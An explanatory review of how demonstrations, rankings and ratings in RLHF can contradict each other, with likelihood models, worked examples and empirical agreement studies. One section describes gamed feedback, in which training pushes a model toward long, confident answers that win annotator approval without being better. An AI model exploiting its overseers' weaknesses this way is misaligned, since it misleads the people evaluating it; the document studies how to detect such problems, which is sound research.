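# Disagreement between demonstrations, rankings and ratings as a test for flawed overseers and gamed feedback

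## The ways people give feedback to AI systems, and why they can contradict each other

Human feedback is the information people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. Developers depend on it because nobody can spell out in code what makes an answer helpful or a summary fair. People give feedback through several channels, and three matter most: showing the system what to do, picking the better of two outputs, and giving an output a score. Quite often these channels disagree by more than carelessness would explain, even though developers usually assume that all three reflect the reward, a single number for how good an output is.

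Cross-channel disagreement occurs when two types of feedback, such as rankings and ratings, imply different orderings or values for the same outputs. It could be a sign that the people giving feedback may have made mistakes, or that the system may have learned to win approval its outputs do not deserve, but it can also be harmless. Little research directly studies disagreement as a test for these problems, and most of the evidence comes from related work on reward learning, crowdsourcing and the psychology of judgment.

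### Showing, choosing and scoring

In a demonstration, a person does the task so that the system can learn from it. With a language model, this usually means writing an answer to a sample request. A demonstration can convey a lot at once, including things the person cannot put into words, but the learner cannot tell which details matter. For example, a grandmother showing a child how to fold dumplings may pleat from left to right because it holds the filling better, or only because she is right-handed.

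In a ranking, a person says which of two or more outputs is better. A ranking of two outputs is called a pairwise comparison. An optician uses one when flipping between two lenses and asking which is clearer. Most people can answer at once, but the optician doesn't learn from the answer whether either lens is any good. Lambert makes the same point about language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

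A rating is a score that a person gives to one output on a fixed scale, like the stars a passenger gives a taxi ride. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is a rating with only two steps. Unlike a ranking, a rating records how good the person thinks the output is, but one passenger may give four stars to a ride that another would give five. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty to people having to score each item consistently without another to compare it with.

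Feedback on a numbered scale can still be a ranking. Lambert describes forms on which 1 means that answer A is much better and 5 means that answer B is. These are rankings because the number compares two answers. Ratings can also be converted into rankings. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) does this by comparing the scores, so that a 5 for one answer and a 4 for another count as a preference for the first. This conversion lets researchers compare ratings with rankings.

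The channels also differ in how much skill they require. Judging is far easier than writing, and many people can recognise a good explanation of compound interest but couldn't write one. Systems that learn from demonstrations therefore depend on the demonstrator's skill, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that they struggle to outperform the demonstrator. The overseer is whoever supplies the feedback, either a person or another AI model. An annotator is a person whom the developer hires or recruits to label outputs.

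### From feedback to a trained system

OpenAI used demonstrations, rankings and ratings to develop InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes what each was for. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to requests. It then trained an existing language model on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is supervised learning, which adjusts the model to make its output more like the human examples.

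The contractors then ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much the annotators would like the answer. Training on rankings pushes the number for a preferred answer above the number for a less preferred one. A developer with ratings can also train a reward model, by having it predict the score.

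In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the annotators, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

At the end, OpenAI asked its contractors to rate the overall quality of finished answers from 1 to 7. The project thus used demonstrations for initial training, rankings to guide further training, and ratings to help check the system. The demonstrations also helped set the reward model's scale. Rankings fix only the differences between answers' scores, so OpenAI set zero at the average score of the human-written answers.

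Other methods combine several feedback channels into one estimate. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, presents a method that learns a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals together. These methods need a human model for each channel, an assumed rule linking a person's reward to the feedback they give. They also tend to hide conflicts between channels, because they look for the reward that best fits all the data, and a compromise may fit tolerably well.

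### One medical question, three verdicts

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The developer has several doctors write the answer they would want the system to give. They write two or three sentences saying that it depends on the tablet and on the person's kidneys, so the person should ask a pharmacist first. The developer then shows annotators two answers from the system. One is short and cautious, much like the doctors'. The other is long, sounds certain and recommends a dose. Most annotators pick the long one. When they then score each answer separately, both get 5 out of 7.

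Going by the demonstrations, the short answer is better. Going by the rankings, the long one is. The ratings make it a tie.

Some of these conflicts are more serious than others. In a strict reversal, output A is preferred in one channel and output B in another. The doctors' demonstrations and the annotators' rankings look like a strict reversal, but the doctors never compared the two answers, so this reading assumes that people who write short answers would also choose them. A tie in one channel and a preference in the other is weaker evidence of trouble, because an annotator who finds the long answer slightly better may still give both a 5 on a coarse seven-point scale. Bansal and colleagues found a mismatch in roughly six comparisons in ten, and ties account for much of it.

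### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for contradictory feedback is that the annotators made mistakes. They often earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards speed, and the work is tiring. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists inattention and time pressure among the ordinary causes of bad labels. Careless errors are scattered, so they tend to cancel out as the developer collects more votes. It is worse when answers fool annotators, because many of them make the same mistake. If one lay reader takes length for thoroughness and a firm tone for knowledge, many others will too, and a larger panel will return the same wrong judgment with more apparent certainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors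 in preference data.

Alternatively, the annotators and doctors may all have done their jobs properly, and the developer may have misread their feedback. The doctors perhaps wrote short answers because they were busy, or because they wrote as they would to a patient they expected to see again. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A developer who takes the doctors' brevity as a sign that brevity is good therefore has the wrong human model. Researchers call this error misspecification when more data will not fix it, as in this case, where more busy doctors would also write short answers.

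Comparisons and scores can disagree even when they reflect the same perceptions, as an example from Casper and colleagues shows. Suppose an annotator always values type A outputs at 1. The annotator values type B outputs at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlooks their merit and values them at 0 in the other 60 per cent. In pairwise comparisons, A wins 60 per cent of the time. If the same annotator gave scores instead, B would average 4 and A would average 1. Comparisons count only how often each type wins, while average scores also reflect the size of the difference. A developer who assumes that the type that wins more often is worth more will see a contradiction and may wrongly blame the annotator.

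Human models can fail more deeply than this because they assume that there is a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters often have no settled view and form one on the spot from whatever the form brings to mind. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, reflect stable preferences. Where the preference is missing, there is no common reward for the two channels to measure differently.

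A third possible cause is the system itself. Suppose the long answer comes from a model that has already gone through many rounds of training on annotators' rankings. In each round, annotators ranked slightly longer, more confident answers higher a little more often, so training made such answers more common. The result is gamed feedback, in which approval rises because of features that please or mislead the overseer, while the outputs get no better. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Casper and colleagues write that models can exploit the gap between what is good and what people evaluate positively, and that RLHF rewards them for doing so. The annotators have the same weakness for confident prose as in the story of the fooled annotators, but here training produces more answers that exploit it, so one would expect the conflict to grow as training continues.

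Finally, feedback may conflict without anyone having made a mistake, because annotators answer a different question in each format. They rank responses by which they would rather read, rate a response by how good it is, and demonstrate by writing an answer they would stand behind. Bansal and colleagues report a case in which the annotators doing the ranking liked one response for its density and found the other dull, while raters marked the dense response down for its density and for straying from the instructions. Both reactions are reasonable. Researchers can also create such a difference deliberately through their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but told their contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An answer to a risky request could do well under the first rule and badly under the second. In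 the medical case, an annotator may have pictured a healthy person who wants a full reply, and a doctor may have pictured a patient with failing kidneys.

### What a second channel adds

A developer who has only the rankings will never suspect any of this, because the long answer would still rank higher after ten thousand more comparisons, just as it would if it were better.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, illustrate the general argument with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. From its readings, the robot can't tell whether the sensor is broken there or the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false. The proof pairs any world, with its true rewards and sensor faults, with another in which the true rewards are reversed and the faults produce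 identical readings. No amount of data from that sensor can distinguish the two worlds unless the designers can assume something about the faults.

According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot that learns only from demonstrations cannot determine whether a person who ignores some feature of the task doesn't care about it or just didn't demonstrate it.

Checks within a single feedback channel are still useful. Asking an annotator the same question twice will expose guessing, but an annotator with a steady bias will easily pass that test. Ghafouri and colleagues point to one annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive". Each can be consistent from week to week and still be measuring something the developer did not ask about.

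Information from another source can resolve the deadlock. Everitt and colleagues find that richer data, such as observations of how a supervisor behaves, can sometimes completely overcome a systematic sensor error. A robot that sees a person never linger in the shower gets a clue it could not get from its own sensor. In the medical case, the doctors' answers provide the extra information because the doctors, unlike most of the annotators, know about kidneys.

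The second channel helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. In the medical case, the same annotators gave both the rankings and the ratings. If a confident tone had swayed their ratings too, both channels would have favoured the long answer, and the developer could have taken the agreement as confirmation. Casper and colleagues criticise the common practice of training on human approval and then evaluating by human approval, because failures in the two are correlated. They recommend combining safeguards with uncorrelated failures, but admit that these may be hard to find. If a developer also optimises a system against the doctors' judgments, the system can learn to please doctors, which makes their judgments a less reliable check. This is the reason for keeping a held-out channel, which the developer uses only as a check and never for training. Even then, a conflict shows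 only that the two channels cannot both be right under the assumed human models, not which one is faulty.

### Disagreement between channels and disagreement between people

Disagreement between channels is different from annotator disagreement, in which different people answer the same question differently in the same channel. Either can occur without the other. If ten annotators all choose a long answer over a short one but all give the short one a higher score, the annotators agree with each other, but the two channels contradict each other. If five choose the long answer and five choose the short one, and each scores their chosen answer higher, the annotators disagree, but the two channels are consistent.

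Annotator disagreement is common even in careful projects. OpenAI's contractors, whom the company had screened and trained, agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Mistakes explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were plain mistakes.

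The two kinds of disagreement are hard to separate when different people use different channels. If one annotator ranks and another rates, some of their ordinary differences will look like conflict between ranking and rating. Even a single annotator is inconsistent from day to day. The noise floor is the amount of conflict that such inconsistency within each channel would produce on its own, and only disagreement above it is evidence about the channels. The medical case has the same problem, but worse, because doctors gave the demonstrations and lay annotators gave the rankings, so the gap between them could come from the channel or from medical training. To find out which, the developer would have to ask the doctors to choose between the two answers as well.

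## Turning demonstrations, rankings and ratings into evidence about one reward

A doctor's written answer, an annotator's choice between two answers and a score of 5 out of 7 are different kinds of data. They can contradict each other only after the developer has used a human model to interpret each as evidence about the same quantity, the reward. The standard way of building a human model makes the three kinds of data comparable but can also hide conflicts between them.

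### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people tend to pick options with a higher reward. In a ranking, the options are the answers on the screen, and in a demonstration they are everything the person could have written or done. Switching a robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it carry on. Jeon and colleagues pair each option with the behaviour it leads to, so that one reward can score them all. They pair pressing the off switch with the robot stopping where it is, and leaving the switch alone with the robot finishing its plan.

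Jeon and colleagues read a punishment as a kind of ranking, in which the person prefers the behaviour they expected to the behaviour they saw. They cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply may work the same way. If so, users who have got used to better replies may start rejecting a reply they would once have accepted, even though its reward hasn't changed.

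People don't always pick the best option, so the model gives each option a probability:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. This is the Boltzmann model, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 2. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving β reduces how often people label a pair correctly from 90 per cent of the time to 75 per cent.

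Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming only that a person settles for something good enough, which on average falls short of the best option by some amount. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption, and the Boltzmann formula is the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β.

### A likelihood for each channel

Demonstrations, rankings and ratings each need their own likelihood, which is the probability that a person would give the observed feedback if a certain reward were the true one.

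For a ranking of two answers, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)]))

Choice probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that they therefore stay the same if the rewards and the noise both grow by the same factor. This means rankings alone can't distinguish annotators who see a large difference and choose carelessly from annotators who see a small one and choose carefully.

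The general formula applies to demonstrations, with a sum over everything the person could have done. This sum is difficult to compute because, as Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) note in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, the set of possible behaviours is large and perhaps infinite. They therefore assume only that the person prefers the demonstration to whatever the system itself produces. For tasks that unfold step by step, such as steering a robot, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each action, because a person can't settle on a whole route in advance when the result of each action is uncertain, as on a slippery floor. They score each action by the total reward it is likely to lead to, then multiply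 the probabilities of all the actions to get the probability of the demonstration.

Ratings need a different formula. Jeon and colleagues cover reward and punishment, a scale with two steps, but no longer scales. *MAVRL* uses the ordered logit model, a standard tool for survey answers. It assumes that the rater has a noisy impression of the reward and a series of cutpoints, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, that divide one score from the next. The probability of a score k is then:

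P(k) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, since going from a 6 to a 7 may take a larger increase in reward than going from a 3 to a 4. A lenient rater has lower cutpoints than a strict one, so the two can give different scores without disagreeing about the reward.

This formula also explains many tied ratings. Suppose answer A has reward 1, answer B has reward 0, and a three-point scale has cutpoints at −2 and 3. Each answer then gets the middle score 83 per cent of the time, and both get it 69 per cent of the time. If the same person ranked the two answers at β = 2, they would pick A 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts that people will often give two answers the same rating but clearly prefer one when ranking them, so this pattern is not a sign of conflict.

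Thresholds can also help with graded rankings, in which annotators mark one answer as slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) estimates the threshold between "slightly" and "much" from the data, and applies the method to reward models built from three language models.

Judgments of single answers can determine the level and scale of the reward, which rankings leave undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in a model where each answer's reward varies around an average, knowing how often each answer clears two fixed thresholds is enough to determine both. Two known cutpoints on a rating scale could provide the same information.

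### Multiplying the evidence

Jeon and colleagues combine channels by multiplying their likelihoods. A developer starts with a prior, which is how plausible each candidate reward seemed before the feedback. The developer multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every demonstration, ranking and rating, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the updated belief about the reward. Each piece of feedback can have its own β.

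One feedback channel can rule out candidate rewards that another cannot. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found that five demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards than five rankings, because each demonstration implies a preference over many alternatives, but that rankings ruled out more when feedback was unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces ambiguity if each resolves something the other cannot, but adds that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities.

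Multiplication also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the reward is known, one piece of feedback gives no further information about the next. Careless slips roughly satisfy this assumption, but weaknesses that people share, such as a liking for a confident tone, violate it. Multiplication then counts one weakness as several separate pieces of evidence. The same can happen when one person gives both a ranking and a rating.

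### How a conflict disappears

Suppose that answer A is accurate and plain, and answer B is polished and wrong. The developer considers two hypotheses equally likely. If people want accuracy, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. If they want polish, the rewards are reversed. An expert who could have written either answer writes A, and an annotator who sees both picks B. The developer assumes β = 2 for both the expert and the annotator.

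| Evidence | Likelihood if people want accuracy | Likelihood if people want polish | Belief that people want accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| Demonstration of A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Ranking for B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.50 |

The demonstration alone gives a probability of 0.88 that people want accuracy, and the ranking alone gives 0.88 that they want polish. Together they give 0.5, where the developer started. Anyone who looked only at the final probability would conclude that there was no evidence yet and might request more of the same feedback.

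More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help. After ten demonstrations of A and ten rankings for B, the belief is still exactly 0.5, even though the data are now very unlikely under either hypothesis. At β = 2, a demonstration and a ranking should conflict about 21 per cent of the time through noise alone, whichever hypothesis is true. A single conflict therefore means little, but ten conflicts in ten independent pairs should happen only about once in six million tries. The evidence that something is wrong is how badly both hypotheses predict the data, and the rescaling step discards it. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) similarly warn that when sources conflict because a human model is wrong, every candidate reward fits badly and rescaling is likely to produce garbage.

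A conflict between judgments may still show up in the training loss, which measures how badly the learned reward fits the feedback. Brown and colleagues prove that if their method's loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward agrees with the direction of every judgment. No reward can do that when the data contain a strict reversal, so the loss must stay at or above log 2. But the loss adds up over all the judgments, so ordinary noise in a large dataset will also keep it above that threshold.

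Larian and colleagues show that in the limit of very high β, every channel turns into a set of strict requirements. The conflict would then be obvious, because the demonstration requires A to be at least as good as B, the ranking requires the reverse, and neither hypothesis satisfies both. But every accidental click would also count as a contradiction.

Changing the assumptions can also produce a confident answer from conflicting feedback. If the developer assumes β = 4 for the expert and β = 1 for the annotator, the combined belief that people want accuracy is 0.95. Swapping the two values gives 0.95 for polish from the same feedback. Neither result shows that half of the feedback supported the opposite conclusion.

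The choice set matters as much. If the expert is a poor stylist who couldn't have written B, they would have written A under either hypothesis, so the demonstration isn't evidence for either one. Only the ranking then counts as evidence, the belief in polish is 0.88, and the demonstration and ranking don't conflict. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may get the choice set behind a demonstration wrong, because nobody observes it.

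As long as β is positive, though, it can change the strength of a preference but not its direction. Two channels that favour the same answer by different margins may differ only in their noise levels. If they strictly favour opposite answers, at least one channel must contain a mistake or be interpreted with the wrong model of the human.

A developer could explain even a reversal by allowing a negative β, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust coefficient, which plays the role of β. The likelihood depends only on the product of trust and reward difference, so reversing the sign of every coefficient and every reward difference leaves the fit unchanged. The developer therefore still has to assume that somebody is basically reliable.

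### Choosing β for each channel

Since β can determine which channel prevails, researchers should estimate it from data, but many set it to 1 for every channel. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters. In their simulations, people used demonstrations, rankings and emergency stops to guide a robot through grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours.

In a calibration phase, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback for each reward, and found the β that best explained the feedback. They then collected five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and inferred that reward from them. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better results than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

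Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best explanations of their feedback at any β, so underestimating β does little harm. If a person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. In the example with answers A and B, after one mistaken ranking the true reward has a probability of 12 per cent if the developer assumes β = 2, but only about 1 in 22,000 if the developer assumes β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't estimate β well to guess low.

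Underestimating how reliable people are can also make the system choose worse questions. In one simulation, people ranked very reliably (β = 10) but demonstrated almost at random (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued the rankings and chose its questions badly. Jeon and colleagues had found it best to begin with demonstrations and refine with rankings. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are noisy, rankings are more informative from the start, even if both types of feedback have the same β.

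In a small study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five rankings for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to use accurately. Fitting β improved the results from demonstrations and made no difference to those from rankings, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and rankings.

Calibration compares people's feedback with a known right answer, so it can expose a poor channel without data from other channels. But it reduces every flaw in the channel to one number, β. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, fitting β helped if the people were short-sighted but not if they were too optimistic about how events would turn out. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly and the fitted β hardly varied between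 rewards, yet the inferred reward was still worse than one inferred with a correct model of the bias. A good fit within one channel therefore doesn't prove that the human model is right.

The method also doesn't test for conflict. If rankings contradict demonstrations and have a low fitted β, the inferred reward follows the demonstrations and the contradiction goes unnoticed. Calibration is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, because people have to give feedback as if they held a reward that someone else assigned them. A developer could ask annotators to judge answers only for accuracy, on questions with known answers, but this wouldn't show how they judge when they follow their own taste.

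More recent methods adjust β more finely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates annotators' reliability and the reward together, without separate calibration. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a different β for each comparison, depending on how reliable the judgment is likely to be. Both methods change how much a judgment counts, but using them as an alarm would require a further step, such as reporting when one channel has lost most of its weight.

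### Averaging rewards and inferring them jointly

Developers can also keep the types of feedback separate and combine them at the end. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types, including demonstrations, rankings and ratings from 1 to 10, in ten tasks such as making a virtual robot run or merging into traffic. They trained a separate reward model on each type, using datasets of about 10,000 items.

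Metz and colleagues then added noise of comparable strength to every kind of feedback. For rankings, they added the noise to the underlying rewards, which mostly flipped the order of clips with nearly equal rewards. In the two tasks they show in detail, the reward models trained on ratings and rankings moved further from the true reward as the noise grew. The model trained on demonstrations started further from the true reward, but noise affected it less.

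A final experiment averaged the six reward models, either equally or with more weight for the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

Neither average detects conflict, because the weights depend on each model's certainty, and two models can give opposite results with high certainty. A developer could compare the separate models before averaging them, but it is less clear what a difference would mean. In a task with a humanoid robot, the reward learned from demonstrations bore little resemblance to the true one, yet a system trained on it performed almost as well as an expert. A low correlation between two channels' rewards is therefore weak evidence that either has failed.

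The simulation also leaves out most of the reasons real channels conflict. Metz and colleagues computed the ratings and rankings from the same true reward, so these could contradict each other only through noise or the coarseness of the scale. In a user study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that human participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, whereas a simulated rater would have given similar ones. Simulations may therefore understate the noise floor.

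*MAVRL* multiplies the likelihoods of its four channels instead of averaging separate reward models. The experiments covered three grid worlds and three control tasks, such as balancing a pole. A score of 100 meant performance as good as training on the true reward, and 0 meant random behaviour. In a grid world with a cliff, this joint inference scored 100, while averaging separate reward models scored 54.9. But using more channels didn't always help. In a spacecraft-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and all four channels together scored 93.5.

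The most relevant experiment corrupted one channel at a time and left the model of human behaviour unchanged. For rankings, the simulated annotators chose almost at random (β = 0.01), while the model was set for careful annotators (β = 5). In the two grid worlds in the main results, the combined method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when rankings, ratings or stop signals were bad, but only 38 to 50 per cent when demonstrations were bad. This is possibly because the probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of many actions, so the error from overestimating the demonstrator's reliability grows with each step.

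This robustness helps a developer learn a good reward, but it doesn't warn them about flawed feedback. The system keeps performing well when annotators click at random, and nothing in the result points to them. *MAVRL* reports its uncertainty about the reward, but conflicting feedback can leave the same uncertainty as a lack of data, as the example with answers A and B shows. The experiment also tested only feedback that was noisier or sparser than the model assumed. It did not test feedback that consistently favours the wrong behaviour, such as feedback from annotators who fall for confident prose.

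## How often ratings and rankings disagree in ordinary use

Suppose a developer finds that ratings and rankings favour opposite answers in 15 per cent of comparisons. Whether that is alarming depends on how often it happens in ordinary projects. The simulations by Metz and colleagues can't be used to estimate this rate, because their comparisons left out pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards, and real ratings and rankings conflict most on such pairs. The estimate has to come from people or AI judges who rate and rank the same outputs.

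### What the 60 per cent figure contains

Bansal and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also ranked them in pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated and ranked 500 of the pairs. Counting equal scores as a tie, ratings and rankings agreed in 40.6 per cent of the human comparisons and in 42 per cent of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

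The remaining 60 per cent or so are less contradictory than they sound, because each channel has three possible results (a win for either answer or a tie) and anything other than an exact match counts as disagreement. The table gives the full human results as percentages of all comparisons:

| | Ranking: tie | Ranking: first answer | Ranking: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
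| Ratings: first answer | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second answer | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In 45.0 per cent of comparisons, either the ratings or the rankings produced a tie and the other showed a preference. They showed opposite preferences in only 14.2 per cent. When both showed a preference, they agreed 65.8 per cent of the time. That figure rests on about 200 pairs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from 59 to 72 per cent.

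Some of the ties may come from rounding. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments for each item. In a related check, they averaged the three scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, answers averaging 4.7 and 5.3 would both have become a 5.

Some of the matches, on the other hand, are luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for this:

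κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Chance agreement is the share of comparisons that would match if each channel kept its overall shares of ties and wins but assigned them at random. For the human table that is 33 per cent, so kappa is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11. Random assignment would also produce strict reversals in 20 per cent of comparisons, not far above the 14.2 per cent that occurred. So the 60 per cent figure exaggerates the contradiction, but agreement is still weak after the ties are removed.

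For GPT-3.5, kappa is only about 0.06. Its strict reversals were rarer than the humans', at 8.9 per cent of comparisons, but mainly because it rarely picked a winner in both its ratings and its rankings. When it did, the winners matched 62 per cent of the time. For the rankings, the researchers told the model to choose one answer, asked again with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the choice changed, which happened in 47 per cent of pairs. Many of these ties therefore reflect the order of the answers rather than a judgment that they were equally good.

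### Two panels of workers

Of the 26 workers, 13 rated and the other 13 ranked, so the human figures mix differences between ratings and rankings with differences between people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as if the same annotators had done both, which would make it much stronger evidence.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well rankings agreed with other rankings. They compared one worker's choice with the majority of three others, and gave half a point when only one side chose a tie. Agreement was 62.7 per cent. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1 per cent agreement between ratings and rankings, compared with 56 per cent expected by chance. Switching from ranking to rating therefore changed the verdict about as much as switching from three rankers to a fourth. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a verdict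 pooled from three people should be steadier than one person's, and that extra steadiness may mask a real difference between ratings and rankings.

Bansal and colleagues also collected another set of ratings on the same scale of 1 to 7, this time showing annotators both answers together. These ratings conflicted with the original ones in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons, about as often as ratings conflicted with rankings. The researchers think that annotators attend to different qualities when they see answers side by side. They may be right, but ordinary inconsistency could produce the same figure, and only a repeat of the original ratings would show how inconsistent the annotators were.

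The difference between panels can't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-3.5 gave both ratings and rankings and they matched no better. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a small test, with a mismatch of 50 per cent.

For both people and GPT-3.5, ratings and rankings conflicted more often when the two answers were close in quality. The average gap between the two answers' ratings was larger when the ratings and rankings agreed on a winner than when they conflicted. The people ranking the answers also disagreed with each other more about the conflicting pairs. A batch of evenly matched answers will therefore produce more conflict than a batch of mixed quality, even if the annotators are equally careful with both.

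### The winner depends on the channel

Bansal and colleagues then asked whether using ratings or rankings affects which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human judges compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

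When the judges ranked the answers, Alpaca on its own won 33.9 per cent of the time. Using a reward model trained on ratings to pick among its answers raised this to 39.2 per cent, and using one trained on rankings raised it to 45.1 per cent. When the judges rated the answers instead, the gains were 5 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the model trained on rankings.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained on the same kind of feedback, but their evidence is stronger for rankings than for ratings. The rankings-trained model led by 5.9 points under ranking, while the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points under rating, or about four instructions out of 553. A safer conclusion is that a clear lead under one kind of feedback can disappear under the other. The researchers found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge and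 with a different reward model.

A system tuned on rankings may look better in rankings than in ratings even when the tuning just picks the best of 64 answers, which exploits the feedback much less than long training can. When people check a second channel for gamed feedback, a gap of a few points in favour of the training channel is therefore normal.

### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided the problem of separate panels by having the same people give both ratings and rankings. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, worked on 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Half the pairs concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. Each annotator rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time and with the items reshuffled, said which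 answer in each pair was better and by how much. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

The annotators' ratings implied the same result as their own rankings in 60 per cent of cases. In another 28 per cent, one format gave a tie and the other a preference, and the remaining 12 per cent were strict reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a kappa of 0.50 between the formats, using a weighted version that treats a tie against a preference as a smaller error than a reversal. Applying similar weighting to Bansal and colleagues' table for human annotators raises its kappa only to about 0.2, so the formula does not explain the difference between the two studies.

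| Feedback | Who gave it | Same result | Tie in one channel only | Strict reversal | Reversals where both channels picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, human | Different people for each channel | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% | 34% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | One model for both | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% | 38% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same people for both | 60% | 28% | 12% | 17–23% |

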